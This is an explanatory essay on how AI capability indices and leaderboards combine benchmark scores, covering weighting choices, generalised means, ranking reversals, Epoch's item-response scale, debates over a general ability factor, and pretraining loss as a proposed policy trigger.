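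The choice of questions also affects the total. The CritPt subset has 40 problems because the firm removed 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it can also solve the 30 removed problems, it would score 84% on the full set. An index score of 58 therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 58% of office work or of any other particular set of tasks.

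The weights reflect more than the importance of each kind of work. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 in September, it doubled the weight on tests with private questions or answers to 40%, to make the index harder to game. The share is now 60%. That is a good reason to trust the index more, but a secure test can still have little in common with a particular buyer's work.

### The case for a single number

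Artificial Analysis calls the index a "helpful synthesis" and is confident that it is more useful than any other metric for comparing language models. It also warns that the index may not apply directly to every use. The tests are mostly text and entirely in English, and the firm measures vision, speech and other languages separately.

A single number helps people cut a list of a hundred models to ten. It is also harder to inflate than the score on one test, because a developer that trains its model for one popular test will gain little on the other eight. Averaging reduces the effect of chance too, since lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. A 66-task test has a standard error of about six points, but for Claude Opus 5.5, the eight tests other than AA-Briefcase together contribute a standard error of at most about 1.5 points to the index. A ten-point gap between two models is therefore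 very unlikely to be luck, but the one-point gap between Opus 5.5 (58) and GPT-6 Astra (57) at the launch of version 5 could easily be.

The index also leaves out price. At launch, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27 per task, while Opus 5.5 scored 58 and cost $10.04. A buyer with a lot of routine work could reasonably accept the lower score to save about seven-eighths of the cost.

### What an average hides

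Sebastian Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher who maintains a gallery of language models, publishes category scores next to each model's total. In early November, Mistral Large 4 had 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. The plain average is about 26, and the official total was also 26.0. (Raschka warns against using his category scores to reconstruct the total, since he calculates them from ratings that can change after the official score is fixed.)

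A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total as Mistral Large 4, but its science score would be twice as high and its knowledge work score much lower. Other summaries of Mistral Large 4's four scores give lower figures. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product, is about 24, and the minimum is 13.

Averaging can also hide changes from one model version to the next. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index, but three points lower on the firm's separate index for coding agents. A software team that upgraded because of the higher Intelligence Index score might have found the new model worse for its work.

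The overall leader may also be the wrong choice for a particular job. When version 5 came out, Gemini 4 Argon had the best score on AutomationBench-AA, 78%, but a total of 50. A company that wanted to automate its sales and support software had good reason to try Argon before any of the five models ranked above it.

### When strength in one field can pay for weakness in another

In any weighted average, a high score in one field can make up for a low score in another, and the weights determine how much. On this index, one percentage point on FrontierCode counts as much as three on AutomationBench-AA.

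Suppose system A scores 80 on coding and 40 on office work, and system B scores 60 and 58. With equal weights, A wins by 60 to 59. If coding counts for 45% and office work for 55%, B wins by 58.9 to 58. The order flips when the weight on coding falls below about 47%. Few people could justify choosing 50% over 45%, and Artificial Analysis gave coding 20% in version 4.3 and 25% in version 5. When two systems are this close, their ranking depends more on the choice of weights than on differences between the systems.

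Whether a high score on one kind of task should offset a low score on another depends on whether the buyer needs the tasks done separately or together. If a firm has 100 coding jobs and 100 office jobs, all separate and equally valuable, and the scores are success rates, A completes 120 jobs and B completes 118, so A's strength in coding makes up for its weakness in office work. If the firm instead has 100 projects that each need a working program and a good report on it, and failures in the two parts are independent, A completes 32 projects and B completes about 35. The product of the two scores is then a better guide than their average.

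The firm with separate jobs could also use A for coding and B for office work. It would then complete 138 jobs, more than with either system alone. For a buyer who can switch between models, the average is mainly useful for deciding which ones to test.

Good performance in one field also can't make up for mistakes in another when those mistakes cause damage. If an assistant writes excellent reports but sometimes deletes the wrong customer's files, improving the reports won't restore the files.

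Leaving a field out of an index gives it a weight of zero. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx in November, although they considered it bad at software engineering. Nine days earlier, Artificial Analysis had ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index. GDPx includes chip design and quantitative trading, which have no test of their own in the Intelligence Index, so both rankings can be correct for the work they cover.

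### Why a third system can reverse two others

Some leaderboards avoid the problem of combining different units by ignoring the size of the scores. For each test, they calculate the share of rival systems that a system beats, then average these shares over all tests to get its average win rate. A win on a physics test then counts the same as a win on a spreadsheet test, and there is no need to convert Elo points into percentage points.

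The drawback is that a system's win rate depends on which rivals happen to be on the list. Suppose A beats B on three of five tests. A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 40%. Now somebody adds a third system, C:

| | Tests 1 to 3 | Tests 4 and 5 | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C is the worst of the three. B gains because it beats C on every test, while A loses to C on two. A developer with several models could exploit this by submitting a weak one that does well on the tests where the main competing model does badly.

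This method is equivalent to the Borda count, with tests as the voters and AI systems as the candidates. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings fully escapes such problems when there are three or more candidates. Suppose a method always produces a consistent order, ranks A above B whenever every voter does, and orders A and B only by how the voters rank those two. Arrow showed that the result must then always follow the same voter's ranking. On a leaderboard, one test would determine the whole order.

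Averaging the scores themselves avoids this problem, because scores contain more information than ranks. If A scores 60 and B scores 59, adding C changes neither score. But someone then has to decide how much a point on each test should count, a decision that win rates were supposed to make unnecessary.

The Intelligence Index is mostly safe from this kind of reversal. The exception is AA-Briefcase, whose Elo ratings can shift when new models are added. The firm freezes the rating used in the index when it adds each model, so later models can't change existing totals. But a model added in September and one added in November may have ratings estimated against different sets of models, which makes a small gap between them less reliable than it looks.

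### Averaging over several degrees of compensation

The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean belong to one family, the generalised means. For $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the generalised mean with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the plain average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The lower the exponent, the less a high score can offset a low one. For Mistral Large 4, these four cases give about 26, 24, 21.5 and 13 respectively. For the invented systems A and B, the geometric mean puts B ahead by 59.0 to 56.6, with no change in the weights.

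The geometric mean is useful for combining unlike tests because doubling every score on one test doesn't change the ranking of systems. In a plain average, the doubling would give that test twice the influence. But the geometric mean depends on where the scale's zero is. The AA-Briefcase formula puts zero at an Elo of 500, so a rating of 1,500 counts for twice as much as a rating of 1,000. If zero were at an Elo of 0, the higher rating would count for only one and a half times as much. Moving zero doesn't affect how systems compare on a plain average, because only the gap between their ratings matters.

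Fares Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this family of means to the ten-domain score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is a plain average. He argues that a system which fails completely at something as basic as memory isn't generally intelligent, however good its mathematics. His evidence is that human abilities depend on one another and that the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. The minimum score would be too strict, since it ignores every improvement outside the weakest domain. He therefore averages over all exponents from −1 to 1:

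$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% (its total as first published) to 24%.

The fall is so steep mainly because GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories. With a true zero, the geometric mean and all the means below it would also be zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with 0.000001, which he considers small enough not to affect the scores, but the result depends heavily on the value chosen. With his floor, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% and its combined score is 24%. With a floor of 0.01 (1% of full marks), the geometric mean would be 39% and the combined score about 36%.

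The range of exponents matters just as much. GPT-5's mean is close to zero for almost all exponents between −1 and 0, so that half of the range adds hardly anything to its score. If Fourati had averaged only from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would have scored about 46%. He justifies the range as moderate, but that doesn't explain why it should stop at −1 rather than at another moderate value.

Fourati also considers what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed. The plain average would rise from 58% to 61%, and his measure would rise from 24% to about 55%. He sees this sensitivity to the weakest domain as a strength. Going from forming no new memories to forming poor ones would be a huge change for a person. But the memory tests ban external notes, so a system that keeps good notes might gain much of the practical benefit without scoring higher.

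Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, between about 10% and 18%, are much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect a percentage on a set of grid puzzles to match a ten-domain average. GPT-6 Astra scored 95% on the same puzzles a year later, but that result alone does not imply that it would score 95% on Fourati's measure.

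The 24% score is better justified than 58% as a warning that the plain average hides a complete failure, but not as an estimate of how close GPT-5 was to AGI. It replaces one debatable choice (full compensation) with three: the floor, the range of exponents, and the equal treatment of every exponent in that range. It is also harder to interpret, since few readers could work out from 24% that most of the drop comes from one domain. Fourati himself recommends publishing the plain average next to his score.

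### Similar totals with different risks

AA-Omniscience, the factual-knowledge test, contributes two figures to the index. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In January, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model therefore failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly, and gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of the whole test.

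Weighting accuracy and not hallucinating separately discourages guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the questions. If it declines the rest, it earns 5 index points for accuracy and the full 5 for not hallucinating. If it guesses instead and gets a fifth of the guesses right, it earns 6 points for accuracy, which would be an improvement on a test that counted only accuracy. But it earns none for not hallucinating, so its total falls from 10 to 6.

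But the hallucination rate determines only 5% of the total, so other strengths can easily outweigh it. The index scores below are from November, and the rates are from November for the two OpenAI models and from late October for the others, as given in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Index score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | 59% |
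| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% |

Carbon and Opus 5.5 are one point apart on the index, but on 100 questions that neither can answer correctly, Carbon would give about 11 wrong answers and Opus about 50. The difference in wrong answers between Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra is even larger, yet it accounts for only 2.4 points on the index, and Astra gains more than that over Carbon on other tasks.

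How often each model is wrong overall depends on how much it knows as well as on these rates. Astra's accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2. With invented accuracies of 60% for Astra and 50% for Carbon, Astra would be wrong on about 24% of the questions and Carbon on about 6%, so a modest advantage in knowledge wouldn't cancel out a difference in rates this large. The rates also come from deliberately difficult questions, so they don't show how often either model gets an ordinary fact wrong.

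A scientist looking for leads, who will check each one anyway, might prefer a model that answers more questions correctly but guesses freely. A pharmacy that lets a model answer customers without supervision should prefer one that answers "I don't know" instead of guessing, even if it scores a few index points lower. But a low hallucination rate isn't always good. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero and get all 5 points.

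The total can also rise while this kind of reliability gets worse. According to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon, Google's previous model, but the hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%. The increase in guessing lowered Carbon's total by about a third of a point.

### Rankings before and after a revision

Artificial Analysis released nine versions of the index in 2026, counting small patches. It replaces saturated tests with harder ones, which shifts the scale. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported that top scores dropped from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced its predecessor. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested it in June and 50 on version 4.3 in September, although the model had not become less capable.

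Revisions to the index lower models' scores by different amounts, which changes how the models rank. The table shows scores across two revisions, using launch scores from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and the announcements of the new versions.

| Model | Version 4.1.1, 3 September | Version 4.3, September | Version 5.0, 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
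| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 53 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | | 52 | 55 |

On its release day, GPT-6 Astra was level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. Before the month ended, it was six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Fable 5.1. Argon then went from one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol to five points behind it.

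Astra ties with its predecessor in the first column but scores higher in the second. The second result is probably the better guide to difficult agent work, because the new tests are harder and more of them are private. For instance, Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Astra and 39.9% for Sol on the upgraded version of Terminal-Bench. The tie may still be more relevant to someone whose work resembles the older, easier tests.

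Even a change of graders can affect rankings when the leading scores are close. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to new AI judges on three tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point and the top of the ranking stayed the same, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between first and third place on many versions of the index.

Revisions also affect claims about whole groups of models. On version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5, the gap was 12 points, with Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights, at 46. Terminal-Bench-Science, which was new to the index, and HLE-Diamond, which replaced an older test, account for nearly 7 of the 12 points. Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A government using the index to judge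 how far open models trail closed ones would have seen the gap quadruple because the firm had changed the tests.

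## Statistical scales and the question of a single general ability

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index. Statisticians can instead estimate the weights from the scores, by assuming that every model has one general ability and that every test measures it, some more precisely than others. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they were never run on the same test. The method produces a number whether or not a single general ability exists, so showing that one exists requires separate evidence.

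### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens near 0% and 100%, so a test that is far too easy or far too hard gives little information about a model's ability.

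Epoch must estimate abilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores alone, which it can do because some models have taken more than one test. Suppose that every slope is 0.1 and that an old model scores 50% on an easy test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 20 points above that test's difficulty, and 12% on a hard test, which puts it 20 points below. The hard test must then be 40 points harder than the easy one. If a third model scores 50% on the hard test, it is 40 points more able than the old model, although the two have no test in common. Giving them the same test would not have helped much, because the third model would have scored about 98% on the easy one and the old model about 2% on the hard one, and scores that extreme are compatible with a wide range of abilities.

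With real data, a computer fits all the parameters at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and it reports a range of plausible values for each model's ability. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ability of 154, with a range from about 152 to 158.

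Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. If Epoch added 10 to every ability and difficulty, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would the expected scores. The expected scores would also stay the same if Epoch doubled every ability and difficulty and halved every slope. Epoch therefore fixes the scale at two points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as a thermometer can be marked at the freezing and boiling points of water. These two models have no uncertainty range of their own, and the range for any other model describes its position relative to them. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65. Since the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 isn't "15% more capable" than one at 130.

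To see how the conversion works in both directions, take two benchmarks that Epoch estimates to be equally difficult, at 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that scores 59% on WeirdML has an estimated ability of

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 145.4 + \frac{1}{0.08}\ln\frac{0.59}{0.41} \approx 150$$

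where $s$ is the score. Its expected score on ARC-AGI, which it may never have taken, is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.21 \times (150 - 145.4)}} \approx 72\%$$

| Ability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The steeper test, ARC-AGI, gives a more precise estimate of a model's ability, provided that ability is near the test's difficulty. If luck had raised the WeirdML score from 59% to 64%, the estimate would have risen by 2.6 points. An equal increase on ARC-AGI, from 72% to 77%, would have raised it by only 1.3 points. The weight of each test therefore comes from the fit, although Epoch still chooses which tests to include.

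Ho and colleagues checked their equation by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average, but some of the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its general ability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted, while several Claude models scored lower.

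Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 but a mathematics index of 160 does as well on maths tests as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. For a buyer with a specialised job, the specialised index is a better starting point where there is one.

### What a step on the scale means

Ten more points of ability multiply a model's odds of success by $e^{10\alpha}$, about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML. On any one test, the multiplier is the same whatever the model's starting ability. Epoch AI therefore calls the scale linear, and says that a step from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

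*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, disputes this, arguing that equal steps on the index are equal only because Epoch assumed a particular S-shaped curve. If one pupil improves from 50% to 73% on an arithmetic test and another improves from 88% to 95%, both have gained the same amount of ability according to the logistic curve, about one unit of log-odds. A teacher could reasonably disagree, and the marks could not settle the question. Another curve might fit the data about as well and make the two gains unequal.

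The essay concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference overall, because ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. Its more serious objection is that test makers design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so a bend in the trend may come from changes in the benchmarks.

Epoch reports that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Around that time, developers began to release reasoning models, and many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. According to the essay, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. If the new tests suit reasoning models, the fitted "general ability" will give more weight to what those models do best, and steady progress could look like a sudden acceleration.

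Epoch also found the acceleration in a set of maths benchmarks and in a measure of task length, but not in WeirdML. The essay argues that these two measures also moved from easier tests to harder, more discriminating ones at about the same time, though it calls its own explanation far from conclusive. The data seem compatible with a real acceleration, a change in the tests, or both, so the claim that progress nearly doubled in speed is much less secure than the claim that Gemini 3 Pro is ahead of GPT-5.

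Using only benchmarks with equal slopes would solve part of the problem, because a given step in ability would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every test. That would be a meaningful unit, but only for measuring success on test questions. A student whose odds of solving exam problems have doubled isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics.

If Epoch stretched one part of the scale and reshaped the curves to match, every predicted score and every ranking would stay the same. The choice of scale therefore doesn't matter to a buyer who uses the index to guess how a model would do on an untried benchmark, but it does matter to a forecaster who extends a straight line through the points to 2030, because whether the trend is straight depends on how the scale is stretched.

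### Adding people and more abilities

Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles like ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. A single ability scale therefore does not fit people and models together, because it would require one of these tests to be harder than the other for everybody.

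A 2026 extension of the index deals with this by using four abilities, and it adds nine groups of people as test-takers, from average members of the public to committees of experts. In a model of this kind, the expected score is

$$g_b + (1 - g_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve, $g_b$ is the score from pure guessing (25% on a test with four options), $\theta_{mk}$ is the test-taker's level on ability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ draws on that ability, and $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one, as in a weighted average.

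The researchers named the four abilities after the tests that depend on them most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. In late August 2026, models were ahead of every group of people on scientific knowledge, partly because they can recall so much across a whole field. Human experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles, but that lead may not have lasted, since GPT-6 Astra scored 95% or more on both ARC-AGI puzzle sets a few days later.

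Four abilities describe the scores better than one, but estimating them requires more data, and the data covered only 6% of the possible pairings. At first, repeated runs of the same statistical model produced different sets of abilities. The researchers got a consistent set only after adding assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything and that a new release will probably improve on its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

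### Evidence for a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. In human test batteries, a single dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores.

AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another maths test. Epoch warns that some pairs of benchmarks share only a few models, and that a long span of release dates raises the correlations, since a model from 2019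 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at the same question with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, as one would expect if every test partly measured the same thing. But many scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

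*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a larger analysis by Ilić and Gignac, who found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of an ability to solve new kinds of problems.

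The percentages from these analyses aren't directly comparable. If $K$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component's share of the variation is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

A high share of variance explained by the first principal component is weaker evidence of a single general ability when it comes from only a few tests. With four uncorrelated tests, the share would still be 25%. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.6, the share is 70% with four tests and 61% with 39.

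### Evidence that one factor is not enough

After removing the general component, Epoch found a second, smaller one. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch's analyst couldn't see what these had in common until a colleague recognized the pattern as Claude's. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component is only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

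Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. He used four older benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, the competition-mathematics set MATH, and the programming test HumanEval) and divided the models by release date.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation between tests | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
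| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 64% to developers using much the same method in 2023, training larger models on more text, and then beginning to specialise in reasoning, coding and the use of tools. This is plausible, but the 64% figure comes from only four models. If the true correlation between two tests were 0.90, a sample of four models could easily give a correlation anywhere from about −0.45 to nearly 1. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

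Saturation may also have contributed. By late 2024, leading models scored close to the maximum on some of these tests, so the remaining differences between them were largely noise, which doesn't correlate across tests.

A comparison with five tests, including GPQA, is somewhat stronger. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, which each had seven models. Krakauer also tested for a break in the trend and got a significant result, but he cautions that each value in the sequence shares nearly all its data with the one before.

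When Krakauer pooled all the models and added new ones in order of release, the share on the four tests never dropped below 90%. The pool includes very weak early models and very strong late ones, and that contrast outweighs the other differences among them. To remove its effect, he estimated how fast scores on each test rise over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below the trend. With 19 models and five tests, the share was 77%, down from 90%. So models that score well for their release date on one test still tend to do so on the others.

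Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, most of the correlations between tests become negative, and he takes this to mean that models gain one skill at the expense of another. The negative correlations are weak evidence for this, because the arithmetic would produce them anyway. The first component weights the five tests almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a surplus on one test requires a deficit elsewhere. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found. However, MATH and GPQA still correlate positively, at 0.59, as do GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.53, which suggests that models differ in hard reasoning and in routine execution as well as in general ability. But in a test against randomly shuffled data, only the general factor was larger than chance would produce.

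### Three explanations for the same correlations

Suppose schools whose pupils win swimming competitions also get the best results in Latin. These schools may attract children who are good at everything, they may be older and larger, or they may be rich and hire excellent teachers for both subjects. The competition results and exam marks would look the same in each case.

Language models raise the same problem. A factor analysis describes the score of model $m$ on test $j$ as

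$$s_{mj} = \lambda_j f_m + e_{mj}$$

where $f_m$ is the model's level on the common factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_{mj}$ is whatever is particular to that model and test. If the scores and the factor are standardised and these leftovers are unrelated, two tests $j$ and $k$ correlate at $\lambda_j \lambda_k$. Nothing in the equation identifies $f$. It could be an ability inside the model, the amount of text and computing power used in training, or the developer's budget for improving test scores.

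Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on each skill separately because customers want them all. Scores on many tests could also rise together, even if the tests drew on separate skills, because newer models tend to have had more training than older ones, on much of the same internet text.

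These explanations make different predictions about a task that no developer has trained on.

| Explanation | All models, old and new | Models of similar date, size and training |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Models with higher general scores do better | They still do better |
| Shared training and release date | Newer and larger models do better | General scores predict little |
| Developers improve everything at once | General scores predict little | General scores predict little |

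An insurer that uses a model's index score to decide whether to trust it with an unusual kind of claim is making an assumption about what produced the score. If the score reflects a single underlying ability, a high score is evidence that the model will handle the new task well. If developers improved each skill separately, the score is evidence only about work similar to what they trained the model for.

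The evidence doesn't settle the question. Release date alone can't explain the common factor, because Krakauer still finds a strong one after removing the time trend. But that factor could reflect model size or the developer's spending. Epoch considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. It regards developers' heavy investment in specialised training data as stronger evidence, since they would need less of it if skills transferred freely. However, developers might be buying the data and getting good transfer as well.

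The obvious experiment is to find an unusual task and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what a model has seen in training. Tests that top models fail also attract more attention than tests on which they do as well as expected, so the best-known examples give a biased picture. ARC-AGI-3 might have been a good candidate, but at launch every leading model scored below 1%, so the scores varied too little to show whether they followed the general factor. By the time scores rose, developers had had months to train on the public games.

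The explanations can all be partly true. A model might get some general benefit from its early training and then need separate work on each profession. Epoch points out that progress could continue across many areas even in the contingent world, but only as long as developers can pay for every improvement.

### Separating ability from size and from flaws in the tests

Researchers can make better use of the scores by including more information about where they come from in the statistical model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares two existing approaches. Factor models, borrowed from psychology, allow for measurement error, such as wrong answer keys, but leave out the size of the language model. Size strongly affects scores, so the "general ability" these models find can be little more than a measure of size. Scaling-law models, from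 computer science, include size but not measurement error, so they treat the quirks of particular tests as abilities.

Kearns combines factor models and scaling laws in what he calls a structured capabilities model. In it, a system's size influences its abilities, the abilities influence its scores, and each score also contains error. He fitted the model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores. The structured model described the data more simply than the ordinary factor model, and the dominant factor that had been a proxy for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the fit more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

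This is good evidence that some apparent general factors partly reflect model size. But the method requires knowing each model's size, which the companies behind the leading closed models usually don't disclose. It also can't remove every flaw. The other tests can reveal a problem when one answer key contains mistakes, but if a developer has trained on the questions of all the tests, the resulting scores will look like ability.

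ADeLe (short for AI evaluation with Demand Levels) starts from the tasks instead of from correlations between models. The ADeLe Team, whose work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, defined 18 scales for what a task can demand, such as attention, reasoning with quantities, or knowledge of a particular science. Experts helped to write a rubric for each scale. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Rate every task on all 18 scales.
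2. Find out how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises, which gives a profile of its abilities.
3. Compare that profile with the demands of a new task to predict whether the model will succeed.

The team tested this on 15 models. They measured accuracy as the probability that a task the model solved had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it failed, so guessing would score 0.5. On kinds of task left out of the fit, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 and averaged about 0.80. The predictions are clearly useful, but many are wrong about individual tasks. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and the team says the scales need updating for today's models and agents.

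The ratings can also show which abilities a benchmark requires. For each of 14 benchmarks, the team listed the abilities that the makers claimed to test and those that the tasks measured. The two lists for SciBench contained five abilities in total and had two in common. For nine of the benchmarks, including versions of the American SAT and LSAT exams, the lists had none in common. These results depend on the team's definitions and on how it interpreted the makers' claims.

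The ADeLe Team criticises the ECI because its scale depends on the models and benchmarks in the data, which change every few months. A rubric does not change when new models are released. The team also notes that factor analyses of language models have found one, two or three factors, depending on the models and tests used. A fixed list of 18 demands avoids that instability, but someone still has to decide that these are the right 18. A buyer with a well-defined task can use the profile, but not a single index value, to see which demand the model is likely to fail to meet.

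### Capability measures as policy triggers

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using a capability measure to decide when developers should stop and wait. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested basing it on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. For a text of $N$ tokens, the measure is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

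where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. $L$ is called the loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. At 0.70, the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, since $e^{0.70} \approx 2$. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they had reached set milestones in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

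Loss has some advantages as a trigger. It saturates more slowly than an exam, nobody has to choose weights, and it can reveal sudden changes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. But loss has no natural unit of capability either, so this doesn't mean the models' usefulness is growing seven times as fast.

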